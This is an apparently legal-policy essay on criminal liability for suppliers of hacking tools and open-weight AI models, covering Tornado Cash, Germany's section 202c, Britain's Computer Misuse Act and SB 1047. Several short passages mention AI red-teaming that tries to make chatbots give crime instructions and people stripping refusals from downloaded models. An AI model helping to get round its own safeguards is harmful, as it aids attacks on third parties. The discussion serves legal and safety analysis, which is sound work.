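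A court in Yokohama acquitted the designer in 2019. The Tokyo High Court convicted him the next year and fined him 100,000 yen, but Japan's Supreme Court restored the acquittal in January 2022. It agreed that the script ran against visitors' intentions, because the site did not tell them about it. But the law applied only if the commands were also improper, and the court did not think they were. It reasoned that the script had only a slight effect on visitors' computers and resembled online advertising, which society accepts and which also uses visitors' machines to earn money for a site.

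The designer had used someone else's script on his own site, so the ruling is not about suppliers. But it shows a court reading a malware law narrowly when the prosecution's main complaint was that users had not expected what the software did. He had to contest a modest fine through three courts to get that reading, which many people in his position would not have done.

### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

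Roman Storm's case is the closest American counterpart to that of Kaneko, the developer of Winny, because both men helped build software that anyone could use for free or nearly so, and many honest people used it. Storm founded Tornado Cash, an open-source cryptocurrency mixer, with two others. Public blockchains such as Ethereum record every transfer on a shared ledger, and investigators can often link an address on the ledger to a person. A mixer pools money from many users and lets each withdraw it at a new address, which hides where the money came from.

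Tornado Cash conceals transfers of cryptocurrency. Thieves find this useful, but it might also help someone who wants to send money to Ukrainians under siege without revealing it, an example from Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*. The law firm explains that Tornado Cash works through smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain. Nobody could alter these contracts, and the founders never had custody of users' money.

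In August 2023 prosecutors in New York charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Shortly before the trial they narrowed the last charge. They no longer relied on the failure to register the business, so they had to show that it moved money Storm knew came from crime or would support it.

The evidence of Storm's knowledge was much more specific than in Kaneko's case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, Storm knew that criminals had moved stolen funds through the mixer many times, for a total of more than $1 billion. He kept the service running after the FBI publicly blamed a North Korean group for the Ronin hack, one of the largest thefts. He and the other founders paid for important infrastructure, promoted the service, and took more than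 $12 million in profits. Prosecutors also asked the jury why Tornado Cash had not adopted safeguards that might have deterred criminals.

Storm's lawyers argued that the mixer was a privacy tool and that most of the money passing through it was unrelated to crime. They compared it to a disappearing-message app, which criminals can also use. The two sides disagreed about how well the mixer's existing safeguards worked. Storm had argued throughout that he could not control what other people did with software that nobody could change.

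On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial and almost a week of deliberation, the jury convicted Storm of the money transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the two more serious charges, laundering and sanctions. The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, said afterwards that the "stability" of the guilty verdict was in question. The deadlock did not acquit Storm of the other two charges, and prosecutors asked for a retrial in October 2026.

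Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say which facts persuaded this one, but it convicted Storm of conspiring to run a business, not of publishing code. Prosecutors supported the charge with evidence that, after the software existed, he paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and took profits while he knew about particular thefts. They would have much less evidence against a developer who uploads a program and has no further part in it.

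In November 2024 a US federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's smart contracts themselves, because they were not property that anyone could own. The ruling did not decide whether the developers had committed any crime. In May 2024 a Dutch court had convicted another founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering over the same software that later divided an American jury, and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He obtained supervised release in February 2025 while he waited for his appeal.

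### The Justice Department's promise to developers

Two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency conference in Wyoming that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). He said that someone who contributes code to an open-source project is not criminally liable without specific intent to assist a crime or join a conspiracy, and that if a third party misuses a neutral tool, prosecutors should pursue that person and not the well-intentioned developer.

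Galeotti also said the department would not approve new charges of the kind on which Storm was convicted where software is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users and gives no third party custody and control of their assets. That sounds close to how Storm's lawyers saw Tornado Cash. But Galeotti did not mention Storm, and he left open other charges where there is evidence of criminal intent. Prosecutors would consider all of a person's conduct, including every service they provide around the software.

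Law360's *Key Points from DOJ's New DeFi Enforcement Outline* (2025) focuses on how much control developers keep over their programs. A developer who can no longer change a program has a good argument against liability for its misuse, but one who still runs the website people use to reach it, or decides on upgrades, may have to act on signs of crime. Law360 warns that prosecutors will look closely at anyone who knew about illegal transactions and did nothing.

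The speech gives developers of hacking tools limited reassurance. Its statement that accessories must intend to help a crime concerns federal law in general, so it should apply to a password cracker as well as to a mixer. However, Huddleston and Storm disagreed with prosecutors about whether their work was "neutral" and "well-intentioned". A defendant also cannot rely on a speech in court as they could on a statute, and a later administration can take a different view. The department's request to retry Storm shows that it did not see its new position as a reason to drop the laundering and sanctions charges.

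### What the defendants had in common

The table covers defendants charged in the United States because their cases are the most comparable. For Hutchins, it includes allegations from the second indictment that were never tested at trial because he pleaded guilty.

| Defendant and software | Sold or free | Marketing | Help for users | Knowledge of victims or misuse | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
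| Huddleston, NanoCore and Net Seal | Sold | Popular with cybercriminals; he said NanoCore was for administrators | Ran licensing for a malware distributor | Admitted intending malicious use | Plea; 33 months |
| Hutchins, Kronos and UPAS Kit | Sold through a partner | Demonstration video; referred buyers to the partner | Updated Kronos | Allegedly supplied a known cybercriminal; no attack by a buyer in the first indictment | Plea; time served |
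| Akbar, StealthGenie | Sold | Aimed at suspicious partners | Hosted the service | The product worked by keeping its targets unaware | Plea; time served and $500,000 fine |
| Fleming, pcTattletale | Sold | Promoted for secretly watching others | Hosted the service | The same | Plea; time served and $5,000 fine |
| Storm, Tornado Cash | Open-source; founders profited | Promoted as private and untraceable | Paid for infrastructure | Knew of particular thefts, according to prosecutors | Trial; guilty on one charge, no verdict on two |

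Every defendant made money from the software and did something for its users after writing it. Those facts matter as evidence, because a seller who deals with customers learns what they want and has a reason to keep them happy. *Lauria* treated a financial interest in the crime in much the same way. Neither fact is an element of aiding and abetting, however, which a person can commit without being paid.

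Kaneko is the obvious exception. He gave Winny away and prosecutors still charged him, though he was acquitted. His case suggests that free distribution does not prevent a prosecution but does remove some of the most persuasive evidence of intent.

### Makers of penetration-testing software

Prosecutors have not, in any publicly known case, charged the developers of nmap or the other standard penetration-testing programs over what strangers did with them, even though criminals use some of these programs a great deal. Metasploit is a free collection of ready-made exploits that anyone can download. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, lets testers imitate an intruder who has already entered a network, and ransomware gangs have used pirated copies for years.

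In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation against unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike, with help from Fortra, the company that sells the program. Internet providers took down 593 addresses where criminals had been running it. Nobody treated Fortra as an accomplice, although it knew that criminals valued its product. Fortra checks its customers before selling to them and tries to stop the pirated copies, so it would be hard to argue that it accepts their use.

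Metasploit is harder to explain this way, because its developers cannot check who downloads the free version. But they publish it openly as a tool for testers, and a great many people use it lawfully. Under the American cases, general knowledge that some users are criminals has not been enough. A magazine's 2007 complaint against Germany's own cybersecurity agency, which had distributed a password cracker, also led to no charges.

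Prosecutors have had about twenty years to act, so the lack of prosecutions is decent evidence of how they treat established tools, but weaker evidence of what the law allows. They may believe that these developers are innocent, or only that a jury would like them. They may also value the help of companies such as Fortra. A little-known programmer with a week-old exploit could make the same legal arguments as Metasploit's developers, but wouldn't have their reputation.

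### How much a guilty plea can prove

Most of these cases ended in guilty pleas, as is usual in the United States, where about nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty. A plea establishes that the defendant accepted certain facts and that a judge found them sufficient for a conviction. Huddleston's plea is good evidence that someone who sells a remote-access program, intending it to be used maliciously, can go to prison for it. It does not show whether he would have been guilty if he had known what his customers were doing but had not intended it.

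Defendants also have reasons to plead guilty that are unrelated to the strength of the legal theory. Hutchins had lost every motion to dismiss and faced ten charges far from home, which he could reduce to two by pleading guilty. A lawyer might reasonably have advised him to do so even if the lawyer believed an appeals court would reject the ruling on software as a device. That ruling does not bind other judges, but prosecutors can cite it, and they can expect the next defendant to face the same choice.

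Official accounts also need to be read with care, because prosecutors write the press releases. The release on Storm's conviction describes the single guilty verdict in detail and omits the two charges on which the jury deadlocked. Plea agreements are more reliable on facts because both sides sign them, but the two sides also negotiate what to include. Dissent noted that Hutchins's agreement gave no figure for victims' losses, and an outsider cannot tell whether there were no losses or the two sides failed to agree on an amount.

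Prosecutors also choose their cases, and they have good reason to prefer a defendant who advertised on a criminal forum to one who published a scanner with careful instructions for administrators. The record of prosecutions therefore shows fairly well which developers prosecutors want to charge, but not how a court would treat the careful publisher. It also omits any researcher whose computers the police seized and later returned without bringing charges.

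## Did these laws discourage legitimate work?

German programmers and publishers withdrew security tools in 2007 and 2008, and several of them blamed the new section 202c. This was a chilling effect, meaning that people gave up lawful work because they feared liability. There is much less evidence that the effect lasted or made computers less safe. Many of the cases that researchers cite today concern laws against unauthorised access rather than laws against tools. Critics have predicted that liability would deter AI developers from releasing open-weight models, but documented examples of this happening are very hard to find.

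### What disappeared in Germany

Programmer Stefan Esser had published a series of flaws in the programming language PHP, along with exploits for them. He removed all the exploits from the project's website just before the German law took effect, according to SecurityFocus' *German anti-hacker law* (2007). Esser did not expect reasonable prosecutors to pursue researchers, but he thought the risk was too great. The government said it did not want to punish penetration testers, but he pointed out that the law itself did not say so.

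Phenoelit, a hacker group known for publishing security flaws, closed its German site and moved its material abroad. The developers of KisMAC, a scanner for wireless networks, also closed their German site and said they would reopen it in the Netherlands. In *Hackerparagraph und Online-Durchsuchung*, Wegener (2008) also mentions that the website thc.org left, but considers such moves unnecessary. Metasploit remained online, but its creator, HD Moore, said he was "staying out of Germany" because the law could cover almost everything his project offered, as quoted in *New German Hacking Law* (2007).

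When a website moves to the Netherlands, its users can still download the same programs, but cuts by the publisher Heise affected its readers more directly. Heise removed 16 programs, including the password crackers John the Ripper and Hydra, from the software it had chosen for a DVD that came with a 2008 magazine issue on computer networks, and expressly cited section 202c as the reason. Its editor Jürgen Schmidt described the cuts in a letter included in the Chaos Computer Club's submission to the Constitutional Court, *Stellungnahme anläßlich der Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen den § 202c StGB* (Kurz, Lindner and colleagues, 2008).

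Heise's removal of programs from its disc is the best evidence of a chilling effect in Germany, because Schmidt named the programs and gave the reason for removing them. Some had been on earlier discs, so Heise would probably have included them again without the new law. Under the Constitutional Court's later reading, most of the removed programs would probably have fallen outside the section, because they were written to test or recover passwords and to check networks.

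Schmidt also described tests that Heise had given up. The magazine used to check whether antivirus products could recognise new malware by creating its own variants of known viruses, which it kept in a safe, and giving them simple malicious functions such as recording keystrokes. Its lawyers warned that this might be a crime, so it left such variants out of its latest short tests. In 2008, researchers found that a mistake in Debian Linux had left thousands of German servers with predictable cryptographic keys. Heise considered writing a program to measure how quickly an intruder could get in, using only its own test server, but dropped the idea after asking its lawyers. It also shelved a video on breaking weak wireless encryption, partly because of legal worries.

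The evidence about security companies is weaker. Kurz and colleagues reported that most of the firms that spoke to them had cut back their services, and that some sent sensitive work to subcontractors abroad. They did not say how many firms they had asked, and they named only one, Code Blau. Its managing director, Felix von Leitner, said practically all its customers that year had asked whether it could still do its job properly. Code Blau reassured them, but von Leitner suspected that other potential customers had never called.

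Most of the firms also said they had a plan to move the affected services or the whole company abroad if prosecutors began enforcing the section literally. Prosecutors did not do so. Rasch (2009) wrote in *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one* that many companies had announced their relocation, but did not name any.

The Chaos Computer Club's weakest evidence is a fall of about 10 percent in published reports of software flaws. An American centre that collects these reports published 8,064 in 2006 and 7,236 in 2007. Kurz and colleagues thought stricter laws in some countries could explain the fall, but it could have many other causes. The figures cover the whole world, and the German section was in force for less than five months of 2007.

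Felix Lindner and the others who wrote the submission also had an interest in the outcome. They wanted the court to strike down the section, and Lindner was a leading member of Phenoelit. This is a reason for caution about the submission's general claims, though it does not cast much doubt on Schmidt's list of programs.

### The complaint about John the Ripper

The online magazine TecChannel tried to force a decision on what the section covered. On 14 September 2007 it filed a criminal complaint against the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the government's cybersecurity agency, for distributing John the Ripper.

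The BSI had put the program on a CD of free security software and had also linked to the developers' website. In a message to the program's mailing list, Wetter (2007) explained that the agency had commissioned the CD so that less experienced administrators could check their own networks. Wetter enjoyed the irony of the complaint and expected it to bring legal certainty "one way or the other".

It brought very little. Prosecutors in Bonn rejected the complaint on 8 October, and TecChannel appealed on 31 October, according to Wegener. In July 2008 Kurz and colleagues still described the question of password crackers as open, because the prosecutors' reasons did not settle what section 202c meant. The case never produced a court ruling. (Rasch gets it the wrong way round and describes TecChannel as the party under investigation.)

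Prosecutors had looked at a well-known password cracker and declined to act, which should have reassured administrators a little. But a government agency that distributes software to protect networks is a very sympathetic suspect, and a hobbyist who posted the same program could not count on the same treatment.

### After the 2009 ruling

The Constitutional Court's decision of May 2009 gave programmers much better reason to think they would not be prosecuted. If fear of prosecution had been the main reason for withdrawing programs, some of them should have returned to German websites and magazine discs. Nobody seems to have counted them before and after the decision, so the only evidence is a few people's opinions.

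In *Strafrechtliche Aspekte der Entwicklung von Open Source Software*, a master's thesis completed seven months after the ruling, Bergmann (2009) examined SIPp, a free program that tests internet telephone systems by flooding them with messages. A telephone company had modified it to fake the senders' addresses, which made the test more realistic but also made the program more useful for an attack. Bergmann concluded that the new criminal law did not prevent the company from publishing its version. He still advised companies to check the law thoroughly before releasing such software, which a small project may not be able to afford.

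Complaints continued long after the ruling. Kriegel and Dejam (2024) wrote in *Zur Strafbarkeit von Datenfunden im Darknet* that German security researchers still often worked in a legal grey area, but they were discussing stolen data that researchers find online. In 2026 Petersen and colleagues, specialists at the German Informatics Society, claimed that researchers could not learn to use hacking tools without breaking the law. That overstates the law, because the court had accepted that a company could use even criminals' programs for authorised tests. Their claim still suggests that the ruling reduced the legal risk more than the fear of prosecution.

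### Fear of access offences

Petersen and colleagues based their white paper on three workshops and several expert interviews in May and June 2026. The participants came from security research, the car industry and groups that campaign on digital policy. They described people who report flaws anonymously, or through the BSI or the Chaos Computer Club, because they fear house searches, confiscated equipment and legal costs. These accounts help explain why people are afraid, but they cannot show how common the fear is. The Informatics Society has opposed section 202c since 2007.

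Their main example is the Modern Solution case, which they describe as a 2021 conviction under section 202c. Scherschel gives a much more detailed account in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*, according to which the conviction came in January 2024 and was for unauthorised access under section 202a. The case is therefore not evidence that the tool offence has discouraged anyone.

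The defendant, a freelance IT consultant, was examining software from Modern Solution for one of the company's customers. The software contained an unencrypted password, the same for every customer, that gave access to a database with the details of about 700,000 online shoppers. The consultant told a blogger, and the company closed the security hole but also reported the consultant to the police. Officers searched the consultant's home in October 2021 and took all the work equipment.

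A local court refused to try the case because the data had not been effectively protected. A higher court disagreed and sent it back for trial, and the local court then imposed a fine. According to Scherschel, the judges on appeal said the consultant could have avoided liability by stopping after realising that the data belonged to other people's customers. Instead, the consultant had taken screenshots of it. A further appeal, to a court in Cologne, failed in July 2025, and in September the Constitutional Court declined to hear the case without giving reasons.

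Tools did play a small part in the evidence. Prosecutors tried to show that the consultant had found the password with a decompiler, a program that turns finished software back into something close to its source code. Scherschel had the impression that they treated having one as a sign of criminal behaviour. This could worry people who own such programs, even though nobody charged the consultant with a tool offence.

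Lilith Wittmann's case also concerned access. In May 2021 she found that a campaign app of the CDU, a German political party, exposed the personal data of more than 18,000 campaign helpers. She reported the flaw to the party and two authorities, according to the Horst Görtz Institut's *White Hat Hacking in der Forschung*. The party filed a criminal complaint for data spying, and the authorities closed the investigation in September. The Chaos Computer Club responded by announcing that it would no longer report flaws to the CDU. The club did change its behaviour, but at least partly in protest.

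Surveys have a similar limitation. For a 2017 study, the computer scientists Gamero-Garrido, Savage, Levchenko and Snoeren asked companies for explicit permission to test their products and surveyed researchers about legal threats. Petersen and colleagues report that more than half of the companies did not reply and that answers sometimes took months. This is good evidence that honest researchers struggle to get permission. It does not show how many gave up as a result, and a company may ignore an email for reasons unrelated to the law.

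In a 2016 survey of more than 400 researchers, organised through an NTIA-convened process, 60 percent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. But 92 percent said they generally coordinated disclosure in some way. Researchers may worry about the law but usually go ahead anyway, in which case the share who worry is a poor measure of how much work is lost.

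In the best-known British survey, run in 2020 by the CyberUp Campaign and the trade association techUK, 80% of respondents said they had worried about breaking the law while researching flaws or investigating attackers. The campaign wants a new defence in the Computer Misuse Act, and security professionals who share that aim were presumably more likely to respond. The question also covered the whole Act, not just section 3A. Much of the worry was probably about the access offence, because investigating an attacker often means entering a computer without its owner's permission.

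### What criminals lost

A large chilling effect might be worth accepting if the law kept dangerous programs from criminals, but Kurz and colleagues argued that section 202c did not. They said that most attacks on German computers came from abroad, that skilled criminals wrote or adapted their own programs, and that anyone could collect malware by opening an email account and waiting for spam. They also cited an analysis of more than 500 break-ins in which nearly three quarters of the attacks required fairly little technical skill.

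Rasch, a former American prosecutor, came to the same view in June 2009. Germany had not prosecuted anyone under the section by then, and he thought it had not reduced the spread of hacking tools anywhere. Neither he nor the Chaos Computer Club measured how easily criminals could get tools before and after the law. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a German law cannot remove a program from a server in another country.

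This argument is in some tension with the claim that the law harmed defenders, because if criminals could easily download the tools from abroad, so could administrators. Kurz and colleagues answered that overworked administrators rely on trusted German magazines and rarely search foreign sites, while criminals are persistent. Heise's DVD fits that explanation well, since the programs it dropped were still available, but fewer administrators would have heard of them.

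The law can have done only limited harm, because Metasploit, nmap and John the Ripper all remained available from their developers. In 2008 Kurz and colleagues described Metasploit as a typical program for security tests. Thomas Springer, who had helped to prepare the Windows version of John the Ripper, wrote on the program's mailing list a month after the law took effect that he was still distributing that version. The documented losses were mostly new exploits, German-language guidance and particular tests, rather than standard security tools.

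### Legal fear among people who test AI models

Independent researchers also test AI models, for example by trying to make a chatbot give instructions for a crime. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' terms of use discourage this work. The terms forbid requests that testers have to make, so testers may lose their accounts or face legal action. More than 350 people signed an accompanying letter asking companies to promise not to punish good-faith research.

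Most of the documented reprisals involve loss of account access. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after testing whether it would reproduce scenes from films. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It thought the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own services.

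These worries apply to models that companies keep on their own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it without an account that the developer could close, although the licence may still restrict what they do with it. If liability discouraged open releases, independent testers would have fewer of the models that are easiest for them to study.

### SB 1047 and changed models

The most prominent dispute about liability and open releases concerned SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. This duty extended to modified versions of the models, including many that other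 people had fine-tuned.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, criticized the bill in *Fortune* in August 2024. She argued that it would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused a model, although no developer can predict every use. She also objected to a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. She thought programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer might later have to switch it off.

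Amendments dealt with much of the second objection by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. They also made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. This did not solve the problem Li had raised about changed models, because someone can remove a model's safeguards for far less than that. The base developer would still have had to take reasonable care against such cheap changes, which are much harder to prevent once the weights are released.

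The prediction is plausible, since a company that faces a large and uncertain liability has a reason to keep its weights private. But supporters of the bill could reply that a developer need only take reasonable care, and that it should not release a model if no reasonable precaution would make the release safe enough. The two sides disagreed partly about how many releases the bill would deter and partly about whether losing them would be bad.

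Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so nobody could observe how developers would have behaved under it. Meta opposed the bill, and in July 2024, while the legislature was still considering it, released the largest version of its open-weight model Llama 3.1. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because Meta trained the model with about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, well below the bill's threshold, and because a company may publish sooner if it expects stricter rules later.

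In 2024, Meta withheld from the European Union its new Llama models that handle both text and images, saying in July that the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. Legal uncertainty clearly affected where Meta offered an open-weight model. But the main dispute was about using Europeans' personal data for training, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of liability for what a modifier does later.

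OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in July 2025 and published it in August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back after release. He did not mention liability. Lawyers may have raised it privately, and a company can withhold a model without leaving a public record. But nobody has yet produced an account of an AI model withheld because of legal risk that is as specific as Schmidt's list of 16 programs.

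## Would publishing an open-weight model be an offence under these laws?

Publishing a general AI model is probably not a tool offence in most of these countries, even if the company knows that the model is good at hacking. British law comes closest to making it a crime, because a supplier there can be guilty if they believe that someone is likely to misuse the article they supply. A hypothetical case shows how the laws differ.

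Suppose a company trains a general language model that drafts letters, translates and writes software. Before release, its testers find that the model can discover unknown flaws in common programs and write working exploits for many of them. The company trains the model to refuse requests that look criminal, keeps the test report and posts the weights for anyone to download. It hopes the free model will attract customers to its paid services. Later, a few people who downloaded the model remove the refusals and use it to break into computers.

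Tool offences apply to this model only because of its hacking ability. The Budapest Convention's offence concerns computer crimes, and the British offence covers only tools for committing offences under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. A model that helped someone make a poison would fall outside both, however dangerous it was.

### Article 6 and a general model

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention covers only devices designed or adapted primarily for computer crime. A general-purpose model is not designed primarily for that, since exploiting security flaws is one of its many abilities. Even a company that trained a model specifically to write exploits would have a good defence, because the Council of Europe's explanatory report treats even "cracking-devices" as legitimate when industry designs them to test its own products.

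It is less clear whether weights are a "device". Under the article, the term includes a computer program, but a file of weights does nothing until a separate program loads it and performs the calculations. A court could reasonably treat the two together as a device, but it probably wouldn't need to decide this, since a general-purpose model fails the "primarily" test.

The company would also lack the necessary intent. According to the explanatory report, the supplier must have the direct intent that someone use the device for a computer crime. The company wants customers, and that goal does not depend on anyone using the model to break into a computer.

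### Germany's purpose test

Section 202c of the German criminal code leads to the same result for a slightly different reason. Under the Constitutional Court's 2009 decision, the section covers a program only if its developer made or modified it for the listed crimes and outward signs show this. Being especially suitable for crime is not enough. The test report records that the model can write exploits, which proves that it is suitable for crime but not that the company built it for criminals.

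The company's advertising could change this. An announcement that the model helps security teams find flaws before attackers do would suggest a lawful purpose. If the company instead recommended the model for getting into other people's accounts, prosecutors could cite that as the kind of outward sign the court described.

The section also covers only "computer programs", and German courts may not extend a criminal statute beyond its wording. A defence lawyer could argue that weights are data and that the program running them is ordinary software. Prosecutors would answer that the distinction is artificial, because the weights determine nearly everything the model does. This argument does not arise under British law, because section 3A expressly includes data.

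The company's position in Germany would be much worse if the law replaced the purpose test with a test of direct suitability, as Albrecht proposes. A model that can carry out a break-in from start to finish is more directly suited to the crime than nmap is. The company would then have to rely on showing that it did not accept the misuse. But it foresaw some misuse and still posted the model for everyone, and the Constitutional Court thought it natural to infer conditional intent from that kind of open distribution.

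### American law without a general tool offence

The American statutes on interception devices and digital locks fit the model badly, because it is not mainly useful for secret interception and nobody designed or marketed it to break digital locks. Prosecutors would probably have to argue that the company conspired with its users or was an accessory to their crimes.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability for generative AI, compares two earlier cases to show how hard such a prosecution would be. Backpage was a website for classified advertisements, including many for prostitution. Its staff rewrote advertisements to disguise what they offered and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after officials warned it that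 the pharmacies' practices were illegal, but prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

The guide attributes the different outcomes to how specific the companies' help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far they had built their business around crime. The company with the open-weight model looks much more like FedEx. It gives everyone the same files and helps nobody with a particular break-in. It also knows less than FedEx, which prosecutors said knew which pharmacies were breaking the law. But the FedEx case is a weak precedent, because the prosecutors did not explain why they dropped it and the judge never ruled on whether knowledge was enough.

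Some American crimes require only recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk. If someone used an open-weight model to attack a hospital's network and a patient died, a prosecutor might consider charging the company that released the model with homicide. According to Just Security, the risk of such charges is currently low. A jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire, and Arizona prosecutors declined to charge the company behind a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. By contrast, a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents.

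The guide infers from these cases that an AI developer might be liable if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and refused to adopt feasible safeguards. That standard suits a company that runs its model on its own servers. Warnings about particular attacks on hospitals would normally reach an open-weight developer after the release, when it can no longer add safeguards to the copies people already have. The developer could still decide not to publish a more capable version.

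### What "likely" means for a million downloads

Section 3A of the British Act has no purpose test, and it covers the weights because they are electronic data. The company does not intend anyone to commit an offence, so it is not guilty under the first subsection. But it is guilty under the second if it supplies the model "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer misuse offence.

As with the password cracker, whether publishing the model would be an offence depends on whether misuse must be likely for each copy or for the release as a whole. Suppose that people download the model a million times and the company expects one copy in 10,000 to be misused. Misuse of any given copy is then unlikely, but the company expects about 100 copies to be misused in total.

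- The chance that a given copy is misused is *p*, or 0.01 percent.
- The expected number of misused copies is *n* × *p*, or 100.
- The chance that at least one copy is misused is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or 1 − 0.9999^1,000,000. The chance that none is misused is about 4 in 10^44, so misuse of at least one is practically certain.

The last figure is based on the assumption that downloaders act independently. If criminals learn from one another, misuse will cluster and the chance of no misuse will be higher, but the expected number will still be 100.

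The company has therefore probably committed no offence if "it" in the subsection means the copy each person receives, but is at serious risk of conviction if "it" means the model in general.

The wording of the subsection slightly favours the first reading. The offence is to supply an article, each download supplies one copy to one person, and "it" refers to the article supplied. But the subsection also covers offering to supply, and posting a file online looks like a single offer of one article to the whole world. The statute does not specify whether a program and its copies are one article or many.

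The government's statements also suggest that the test applies to individual copies. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, reported on its page about the *Police and Justice Act 2006* that the Home Office seemed to be asking whether each individual instance of an article was more likely than not to be used in an offence. On that test, more than half of the million copies would have to be likely to be misused, about 5,000 times the rate the company expects. The government later told the House of Lords that "likely" meant a strong possibility. That may be less than 50 percent, but it is still far above one in 10,000.

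The other reading would make the offence absurdly broad. If a program is downloaded a million times, at least one copy will probably be misused once the chance of misuse per copy exceeds about one in 1.4 million. Hardly any popular software that an intruder might find useful could stay below that rate, so publishers of web browsers and programming languages would also risk committing the offence.

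The questions in the prosecutors' guidance about lawful use and installations also fit the first reading better. But the security researcher Richard Clayton pointed out in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* that the guidance left out the Home Office's 50 percent test, and that its questions help prosecutors decide whom to charge but do not determine how a court should interpret the offence.

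The company would also fare rather badly under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on the day of the release, because the model would have no installations yet and nobody would be selling it. The company could improve its position by first giving the model to a vetted list of security professionals and publishing the weights a few months later, when it would know more about how people use the model. This resembles the tiered releases that Özcan and colleagues recommend for safety reasons, although they would widen access only on evidence that the model's risks are manageable.

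The company probably does not commit the British offence, because assessing each copy separately fits the wording and the government's explanation better. Without a court ruling, a cautious lawyer would still hesitate to call the release legally safe. The maximum sentence for a supplier is two years in prison, even when the attacker who uses the article causes deaths and faces life imprisonment.

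British law may not apply to foreign developers. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, conduct abroad has a link with Britain if the accused was a UK national and the conduct was also a crime where it took place. The Act defines a UK national as an individual, so a company cannot meet this condition. Prosecutors could try to argue that a company in California or Beijing supplies its model in Britain whenever someone in Britain downloads it. Unless that argument succeeded, the offence would mainly apply to companies that release models from Britain and to UK nationals who work for developers abroad.

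### The test report as evidence

Prosecutors would want the company's test report because it shows what the company knew the model could do, such as write working exploits. The report is weaker evidence of what the company believed users would do, which is the belief that section 3A(2) requires. A separate estimate of how many downloaders would offend would be more relevant, but it could also help the defence. An estimate that one copy in 10,000 would be misused shows that the company expected about 100 crimes from a million downloads, but also that it thought misuse of any given copy very unlikely.

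The report matters little under laws that require a criminal purpose, because a company can know about a dangerous ability without wanting anyone to abuse it. It matters more where belief or acceptance is enough. A company that never tested its model might truthfully say that it had only a vague suspicion, and British prosecutors accept that suspicion is not belief. Similarly, Kaneko escaped conviction in the Winny case partly because he had no reliable figures on how people used his program. These rules could lead companies to test less, or at least to write less down.

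American law limits the advantage of ignorance through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that cancelled its hacking tests on a lawyer's advice might therefore gain nothing. But a small developer that never thought to test for hacking ability could still benefit from not knowing.

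A company that tests its model can also use its report to show that it acted in good faith by looking for the danger, training the model to refuse criminal requests and perhaps delaying the release while software makers fixed the flaws the model had found. In Germany, this would help the company argue that it had not accepted the misuse. Just Security describes a demonstrable commitment to risk assessment, transparency and better safety practices as the best protection against liability. It also warns that companies that suppress internal warnings may expose themselves to prosecution.

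How the company responds to the test report therefore matters more than the report itself. Careful testing followed by a changed or delayed release is good evidence for the defence. But the report would be strong evidence for the prosecution if testers had warned in it that the model could take over hospital networks and executives released the model unchanged the next day.

Safeguards are weaker evidence of good faith for open weights than for a model on the company's own servers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), a cybersecurity newsletter, cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and easily. A company that knows this can hardly claim it relied on refusals to stop determined criminals. It has to test the model with refusals switched off to learn the real danger, and the results will look worse in court.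 If the law treated such results as proof of guilt, it would discourage the most useful kind of test.

Licence terms raise a similar problem. If the company requires everyone who downloads the model to promise not to commit crimes with it, the promise is poor evidence for either side. One reader replied to Light Blue Touchpaper's post that such a promise proves the supplier knew misuse was possible. It does, but almost all software suppliers know this, and the subsection requires a belief that misuse is likely.

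### Where models differ from hacking tools

The hypothetical figures also show where the comparison with hacking tools is weakest. Suppose another developer publishes a program that only exploits software flaws, and 150 people download it, including the same 100 criminals. The chance that a given copy is misused is now about 67 percent, so a developer who knows this is probably guilty under section 3A(2). The general model gives those 100 people the same ability, but its developer is probably innocent because 999,900 other people downloaded it to write letters and software.

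This result makes some sense, because a ban on the general model would deprive far more people of something useful. But tests based on the proportion of criminal users or the developer's purpose do not measure total harm, so a developer can gain legal protection by putting a dangerous ability inside a popular general product. Among the tool offences in this comparison, only China's directly depends on the scale of a supplier's activity, through its thresholds for recipients, income and economic harm.

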